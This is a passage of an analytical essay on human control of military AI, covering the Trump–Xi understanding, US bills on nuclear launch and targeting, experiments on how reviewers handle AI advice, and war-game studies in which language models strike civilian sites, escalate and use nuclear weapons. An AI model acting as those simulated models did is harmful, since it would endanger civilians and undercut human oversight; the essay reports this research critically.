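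The understanding between Trump and Xi is much less clear. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC what they had agreed about AI. His words are in a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent used "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He gave two versions:

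- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version would cover every target that Maven proposes, while the second would cover only large operations. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks, though a nuclear launch is a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, because an officer who clicked "accept" on a recommendation after ten seconds would be involved in the decision without necessarily controlling it.

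China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. In its report on the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is a general remark about the security risks of AI and contains nothing about military decisions. The terminology is also unsettled. When reporters asked in September about the American use of "super intelligence", a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China respected the choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). A binding agreement would have to settle whether the term includes, for example, a small model that sorts infrared signals.

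There is no sign that the understanding is binding. Neither government has published a text, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how it would work. For now, it is best treated as one American official's description of a conversation. The 2024 statement is the firmer commitment on nuclear weapons because both sides put it in writing.

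Some less prominent agreements may prove more useful. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). A telephone call is one of the few checks on a false alarm that does not depend on one's own sensors or software, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

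Russia has made no comparable public commitment on AI and nuclear launch. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February 2026. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reported that Trump wants a successor that includes China, but that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

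### The launch ban and the Gillibrand bill

American law may soon go further than any of these statements. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next defence authorisation act. The draft, which also sets wider rules on military AI, would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed one in March 2026, arguing that some command decisions are too consequential for machines, however good the machines are, according to her office's *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026).

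A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June would also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). The committee left out this restriction on targeting. If a president decided to retaliate and software chose which cities and bases to hit, Gillibrand's bill would prohibit it, while the committee's ban would allow it because a human decided to launch. Her version takes better account of how a president would decide, which is by picking from a short list of options that other people or programs have prepared.

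A ban on AI targeting could forbid too much. Computers have helped match American warheads to targets since the 1960s, and the same kind of software can estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. A president would be worse off without that estimate. The bill would need to distinguish programs that pick targets from those that calculate the consequences of hitting them, which may be difficult with modern planning tools.

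Published summaries of Gillibrand's bill also differ on how it treats nuclear uses of AI. Her office calls the nuclear provision a prohibition. Defense One (2026) lists nuclear missions among the "high consequence" uses of AI that would need written approval from an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress's defence committees 15 days before deployment or, in some circumstances, within 48 hours after it. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) includes nuclear targeting in the same category. Perhaps the ban applies to software that selects targets or launches weapons, and the approval rule to software that helps people do so.

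For early warning, the approval rule in Gillibrand's bill may be more valuable than the committee's ban. The ban would not affect a program that estimated the likelihood of an attack for NORAD's crews, because such a program would not make decisions. If missile warning counted as a nuclear mission under the bill, a named official would have to approve the program in writing, and Congress would learn that it existed.

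## Experiments on people and language models making these decisions

Governments defend targeting software by pointing to the person who reviews its output. That person can fail through automation bias, or through the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, which is the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people, partly because of errors in the automated identification of targets, as Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recount. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system, an example that comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

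### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Later work builds on an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

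People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their predicted chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners. But their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

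In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI.

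Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The number of rounds behind it is almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

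The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not show that training made the difference. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the other group. The test was easier on reviewers than real targeting work in one important way, because participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, while an officer using Maven usually sees the software's label first.

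In the experiments closest to real targeting work, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting decision-support system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might kill many civilians. This is the best available evidence against the idea that soldiers accept whatever recommendations appear on a screen. But a general reluctance to strike doesn't show that they can spot the wrong recommendations. A reviewer who rejected half of all targets at random would also look averse, but would catch only half the errors.

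The result is also consistent with the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza, since the army had reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's list wholesale. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than operator bias. Experiments on individuals who are free to reject an algorithm's recommendations cannot measure the effect of such procedures.

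Civilian participants have sometimes been far more compliant. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in briefly shown images. When a robot randomly disagreed with them, participants reversed their decisions in most cases. The images were deliberately ambiguous, so participants had little information beyond the robot's assessment.

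Evidence on experienced officers is scarcer. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI. The survey did not measure whether they notice AI's mistakes.

Adding a human reviewer does not always improve the result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review, led by Michelle Vaccaro, of more than 100 experiments across many kinds of work. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the person, but working together helped when the person was more accurate. The pairs still beat people working alone, so these results are not a reason to remove the software. They suggest that a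 reviewer is most useful when he or she has information that the software lacks.

### A choice of one

Software can also limit a reviewer's choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, recruited 280 people online to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and analysed results from 274. The screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one selectable, depending on the group. In the first nine emergencies, the AI never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure.

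People who could select only one action felt much less responsible for the crash than the other groups and reported less influence on the outcome. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also decided faster and more accurately, but cutting the list from six actions to four or two brought no measurable improvement. All the groups assigned the drone's developer about the same share of responsibility, so the one-action group did not shift its blame to the developer.

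An officer looking at one recommended target and an approval button is in a similar position to that group. The comparison is limited because the participants were laypeople and no one could be hurt. Faas and colleagues also did not test an AI that removed the right action and left a wrong one, so the study shows little about catching errors. Feeling less responsible also does not change who is legally responsible.

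The finding could be misused. If two options are enough to make people feel responsible, a designer could add an obviously bad target beside the recommended one, and the officer would feel more responsible without having more control. Faas and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not count as oversight.

### Language models choosing targets

Language models can propose a whole course of action, so researchers have mostly tested what they would do if put in charge. Two studies from 2024 started this line of work. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. AI companies have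 since replaced all the models in both studies.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's simulation to the law on targeting. Three models each played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, six copies of one model ran six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian places, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Five more were on "dual-use" sites, such as bridges and power stations, which may be lawful targets if they contribute to the enemy's military action.

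| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six countries that each take three actions per turn can take 252 actions over 14 turns. A program that picked actions at random would have attacked about 42 civilian sites per simulation, so all three models were clearly avoiding them, though not reliably. Even one deliberate attack on a refugee camp would be a war crime. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

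Drinkall also estimated how many civilians would die in a strike on each type of civilian or dual-use target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates for each target are rough, since each is based on three past attacks, but the models did move towards more harmful targets as the crisis went on, which a test of a single decision would not show.

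The study found little sign of regional bias. The region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian sites. Gemini-2.5 attacked dual-use sites 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each attacked them about 1.5 times as often in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. The study ran ten simulations per model in each region, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

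Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The simulation also labelled every target correctly, so it tested whether a model would choose to bomb a known hospital. It did not test mislabelled targets such as the school in Minab, which was on the target list because a database wrongly classified it as a military site. A model that always applied the law correctly could still recommend that strike if it relied on the database.

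### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
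|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model's percentages are based on 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself, so 7% is a single game. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Both times it reached that level, the game's simulated accidents had raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions or surrender.

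Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Because the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The result still matters for early warning, where nearly every decision has a deadline, because a model that is restrained in tests without time pressure may not be restrained under it.

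The game's rules explain some of the aggression. The side that escalated more gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Some prompts also included a warning that the attacker might not get the opportunity again. A model that played to win would therefore escalate. The experiment had no human players for comparison, and Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from CSIS and Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. Scale AI builds planning software for the Pentagon. The study collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Each question described a situation and asked what a named country should do. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

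Both studies tested GPT-5.2. If it had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average in Payne's study. The actual figure was 64%. The difference probably comes from the opponent, the deadlines and the reward for escalating, so neither rate measures the model's general tendency to use nuclear weapons.

Models' answers also vary within a single study. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect the countries' real policies. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026),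 Touchent found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

These tests include newer models than the 2024 work, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of the models that AI companies released in autumn 2026. They also used general versions of the models, while a military version may have different instructions and access to classified documents. Jensen and colleagues say each such system needs its own evaluation.

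The bigger gap is that no person receives the models' advice. In Drinkall's and Payne's simulations the models act as governments, and in the CSIS study their recommendations are not given to anyone. An officer might immediately reject a proposal to bomb a hospital, so the dramatic failures may be less dangerous than they look. Planners worry more about bad advice that sounds plausible, and the simulations cannot show how often an officer would accept it.

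### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Giving people independent information has the best support, though much of the evidence is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people check the machine's answer for themselves. The aircraft experiment also supports this, because participants relied more on the AI when they were less able to verify its advice. They were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and sometimes gave them less time.

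More time should help for the same reason, but the experiment changed the time and the pictures together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from time. None of these studies compared a 72-second review, the time available to a 20-person cell at the US Army's target rate, with a half-hour review.

What people are told about a system's reliability affects their decisions. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they said testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good judgement. But both advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the cadets were relying on an uninformative label. A reassuring label on a poor system would presumably influence people just as much. These experiments also did not test the effect of showing a confidence score for each target, as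 targeting software usually does.

Explanations have mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. But according to the review that Kahn and colleagues cite, simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Training is promising based on the West Point comparison, but only a randomized trial could show how much it helps.

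Asking a language model the same question several times takes little effort and can reveal unstable advice. But consistent advice can still be bad. In the CSIS study, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The safeguard governments rely on most is requiring a human to approve each recommendation, but these experiments give little reason to trust it on its own. Armed forces could test it fairly easily by slipping files with known errors into an exercise and varying how long reviewers have to check each one. Airports already run a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice.

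## The Pentagon's rules and the bills in Congress

No single American rule governs software that recommends targets. The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can attack by themselves. A system like Maven comes under more general rules on the law of war, targeting and buying software. The Pentagon wrote many of these rules and can change or waive them. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a framework that would put some of the Pentagon's rules into law and extend them to decision support.

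### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explains that the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon, but does require broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). An officer who assesses an area and then releases a weapon that picks its own targets there could meet the standard.

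The directive's definitions largely exclude software that only recommends targets. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, not autonomous, if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them, as long as the operator makes the selection. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, and Maven is most naturally described as one of these.

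"Selection" here means only the determination that a target is to be engaged. An officer who clicks "accept" has therefore formally selected the target, even if software found it, ranked it and left the alternatives off the screen.

The directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a system before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt, and stand-alone targeting programs don't require a review.

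Congress has mostly responded with reporting requirements. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must also notify them within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it need not tell the committees if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

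On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave Defense Secretary Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The stated aims, which include the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, could lead to stricter rules for decision support, looser ones, or none.

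### The rules that do reach Maven

The law of war binds commanders whatever software their staff use. A Pentagon directive requires forces to comply with that law, have legal advisers available and report suspected violations. Joint doctrine sets out the steps of targeting, and commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. These rules apply to the decision to strike, but they do not set an acceptable error rate for the program that recommends a strike or a minimum time for checking the recommendation.

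Lawyers have reviewed new American weapons since the 1970s under a Pentagon policy that covers the purchase of weapons and weapon systems. It is unclear whether a program that ranks buildings, as Maven does, counts as either, so lawyers may examine thousands of Maven's recommendations without the program itself having had a legal review.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, by contrast, emphasizes speed. In the memorandum, Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and calls for the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's main projects is to build AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. The memorandum also requires new contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's model. The Arms Control Association reads this as a sign that the Pentagon would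 reassess its earlier restraints.

The strategy lists testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid deployment, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could therefore waive a testing rule that exists only in a Pentagon instruction, but not one that Congress has written into law.

An existing law, the 2026 defence act, should eventually cover Maven. It requires a Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including their performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and Maven has more than 100,000 users. But the first required assessment would come almost two years after the attack on Iran, and Congress set no standard that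 systems must meet. A specialised targeting model with 50 users would not count as major.

### Buying the software

The Pentagon buys most custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which it designed for frequent updates. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an imaginary AI program and an ordinary software program through the pathway's planning phase on paper. They divided the work into episodes and checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support at each point where a program office must write a document or make a decision.

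The pathway handled cybersecurity and step-by-step delivery well. It gave weak or no guidance on where training data came from, when to retrain a model and what to do if its performance declined. Controls for human oversight were scattered across supplementary guidance rather than built into the documents and decisions a program office uses to run the pathway. Of the 20 governing documents that Lugo and Davis list, only five deal specifically with AI, and all five are supplementary. An office can therefore complete its acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support strategies while its treatment of human review depends on how local staff interpret the remaining guidance.

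Lugo and Davis studied documents rather than actual purchases, and they collected them in November 2025, before the new AI strategy. A good program manager may read and follow the extra guidance. But a manager under pressure to deliver in 30 days is likely to start with the required paperwork, so Lugo and Davis sensibly recommend adding AI requirements to the existing documents and creating a branch of the pathway for AI.

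### The offices that check

The Pentagon has had two bodies that could find out how targeting works in practice, and it has cut both.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm after the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021 and press investigations of earlier air wars. The plan, published in August 2022, created a centre for civilian protection, put specialists in the regional commands and told staff to guard against confirmation bias when identifying targets. A 2023 instruction made the plan standing policy. In early 2025, according to press reports, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to close the centre and the office that handled civilian-harm policy. Congress had written the centre into law, so the Pentagon could remove its staff more easily than it could abolish it.

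The programme suited decision-support software because its specialists asked who lived near a target regardless of whether a person or software had nominated it. It might not have saved the school in Minab. Wes Bryant said everyone knew the no-strike list was out of date, and he was describing a period when the programme still had its staff, though they were at least working on the list.

The second body is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46. The Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would also cut its funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee would nonetheless assign this office to test AI for targeting.

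### What the Senate committee approved

The annual defence bill sets policy for the armed forces and authorises most of their spending (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June 2026. Its AI framework, which the Republican majority accepted, largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also includes much of a proposal by another Democrat, Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

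The framework is section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), as published by Bill Sponsor. It sets a policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. It also goes beyond Directive 3000.09 by covering AI that supports lethal targeting by validating a target, deciding to engage it, acquiring it during an attack, or working out how to attack it.

That would include much of what Maven does. It may leave out the earlier steps of searching images and proposing candidates, since the section excludes whatever it does not list. A program that scored people, as Lavender reportedly does, might fall outside the section if its owners said that it only suggested whom to investigate.

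**Supervision and intervention.** Operators must be able to supervise a system during a mission, and commanders or operators must be able to intervene or stop its use of force. Manual control must remain possible if an enemy jams or deceives the system. All three duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design", so a designer who leaves no room for intervention could argue that intervention was not appropriate to the design. The duties also refer mostly to weapons, so it is unclear what intervening would mean for a program that only produces a list.

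The system must give operators enough information about its status and logic to understand and oversee it. It must also record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after the attack. Record-keeping is one of the most useful requirements for decision support, because the records would show whether an officer opened the evidence before approving a target. The requirement would be harder to meet with a system based on a large language model. Such a system can store the prompt and the answer, but the model's written explanation may not describe how it reached that answer.

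**Review before use.** The bill would require the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defense secretary designates, to verify a system before development and again before fielding, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Requiring a legal review at both stages would largely settle whether the United States must conduct one for covered decision-support software. The process would cover more systems than the directive does but require fewer senior approvals, and the under secretary for policy would lose a formal role.

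A verification would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". If the Pentagon replaced a model every month, one verification could cover 36 versions. That would be reasonable for small corrections, but a new language model can behave quite differently from the last one even if the interface looks the same.

**Testing.** The test office must ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, regardless of how the Pentagon bought them. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, and significant changes require further tests. The testing rules apply in full only to systems in the higher of two risk levels. A weapon's level depends on the danger to human life. An AI capability falls in the higher level if it uses protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the mission.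 The committee intended the levels to help prevent civilian harm, but a tool that wrongly listed a school as a target might not qualify for the higher one, because the campaign could continue without difficulty.

The bill would require the Pentagon to keep a repository of reports on failures and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases where AI selected a target that did not fit the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. Every wrong recommendation that a reviewer caught could therefore become evidence about how well the software works. The usual secrecy rules would apply to the contents. Congress would get an annual report on how the Pentagon was administering this section of the bill, but the report would not have to include error rates.

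Two other parts of section 1647 could undo much of this. The first is a list of exceptions, copied largely from Directive 3000.09, that includes "systems that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon could cite those words to exempt Maven from the rules on human judgment, review and testing, leaving little more than the incident repository. The list is better read as limiting only the rules on autonomous weapons, because the section introduces it as a list of such weapons and a later subsection expressly includes targeting AI. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting one line.

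The second is a clause under which nothing in the section prevents the rapid deployment of AI "in a national security crisis", conflict or war. Targeting software is mostly used in those conditions. The clause also describes the framework as temporary until the technology matures, but does not specify who decides when it has matured.

### Would it have exposed the old entry in Minab?

The school in Minab was on the target list because a military database still classed it as part of a base. The table shows how the committee's requirements would apply to that mistake. The last row comes from section 1650, a separate provision that would require suppliers' AI to cite sources for the text and images it produces.

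| Requirement | Could it have exposed the outdated entry before the strike? |
|---|---|
| Supervision and means of intervention | Probably not, since nobody watching had a reason to stop |
| Records of data, logic and operators' actions | No, but they would help investigators afterwards |
| Monitoring of changes in data inputs | Yes, if it included the target database |
| Realistic testing | It could have revealed the general problem |
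| Incident repository | Only if someone had reported a similar case earlier |
| Cited sources | Perhaps, if the citation showed the date of the last check |

The monitoring requirement comes closest. Before a system is fielded, officials would have to confirm that someone was watching for changes in its environment, data or use that could make it fail. The conversion of a barracks into a school is such a change. But the requirement applies to the AI capability, and the Defense Intelligence Agency runs the database. Maven's managers could reasonably say that they had monitored the connection to the database and that its contents were another agency's responsibility.

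Testing a random sample of a target database can show that some entries are out of date, but it will probably miss any particular one. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 entries are out of date and testers compare a random 300 with recent images. The chance that they find at least one bad entry is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, which should be enough to alert the department to the problem. But the chance that the sample includes any particular school is only 3%. Protecting that school requires checking every target shortly before a strike, which Maven can reportedly now do.

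The incident repository would not have included the best warning, the 2019 report from the analyst who noticed the school, because it concerned a database error and involved no AI. Every recommendation should show when a person last confirmed what the building was, and a commander should not be able to approve it if that date is too old. Section 1647 requires neither, though this simple addition would help more than several of the existing clauses.

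The records would still matter to the families and Congress because they could show which entry Maven used, what appeared on the reviewer's screen and how long the reviewer looked at it.

### Too weak or too slow?

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The Senate text partly addresses this by defining "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to exercise "informed human agency", which includes understanding the situation and being able to stop the system. But it sets no minimum time for review and does not require reviewers to have evidence from a source other than the software, though experiments suggest that independent information helps reviewers most.

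Another provision, section 1649, would require the Pentagon to study whether AI makes personnel rely too much on its output or lose skills. It suggests controlled experiments with and without the software. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law.

Other critics want stronger protection for civilians. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, credit senators with steps to regulate the technology but argue that important gaps remain. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to put robust safeguards in the final bill. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. A separate Senate bill, in the text published by GovInfo, would cover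 weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because the bill uses "or" rather than "and", it would cover a weapon that only identified targets, but it might not cover a program that is not part of a weapon.

The main argument against detailed rules is that they cause delay. Hegseth's strategy assumes that an enemy will adopt new models quickly and that a force waiting for paperwork will fall behind. Basumallik and colleagues also take the risk of rigid or obsolete rules seriously, and suggest that a detailed law should expire after one or two years unless Congress renews it. A fixed expiry date would be clearer than the committee's promise that its rules are temporary.

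Delay is a serious objection for defences against incoming missiles, and the committee exempted supervised systems that stop a sudden or mass attack by firing at equipment such as missiles. The objection is much weaker for fixed targets. American staff had prepared many of the Iranian targets years in advance, so a few more days of testing or checking would rarely have made them miss the chance to strike. The three-year verification also means most updates would not need a new review. The greater risk of delay comes from the test office, which would get a large new job with half its former staff. If reviews then took months, commanders would have a good argument for using the wartime clause.

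### From the committee to the December text

The House Armed Services Committee took a lighter approach than the Senate. It proposed an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme and an update of the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The Pentagon would have a year to write the new policy and would keep more discretion over its content. The House proposal is better than the Senate's for accountability in one respect, because it requires procedures to identify the human commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. Had they been in place, such procedures should have identified who was responsible at Minab.

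The Senate bill then stalled. On 14 July, 50 senators voted to begin debate and 46 voted against, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon as the background to the bill. In mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

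On 8 December the House and Senate each released a version of the defense authorization bill but had not resolved all their differences, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) calls the House committee's release the final version. The House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a text that the two chambers have negotiated. It also includes a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Section 1647 can be attributed only to the Senate committee that approved it in June, and it will not bind the Pentagon unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

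## Suppliers that limit military use of their software

A company that sells AI to an army can restrict its use by contract, without an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to build prototypes, in part to help the armed forces make decisions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract documents, which the Pentagon released, heavily redacted, only after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Within months of signing, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over what the military could do with Anthropic's model, Claude.

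### The uses Anthropic refused

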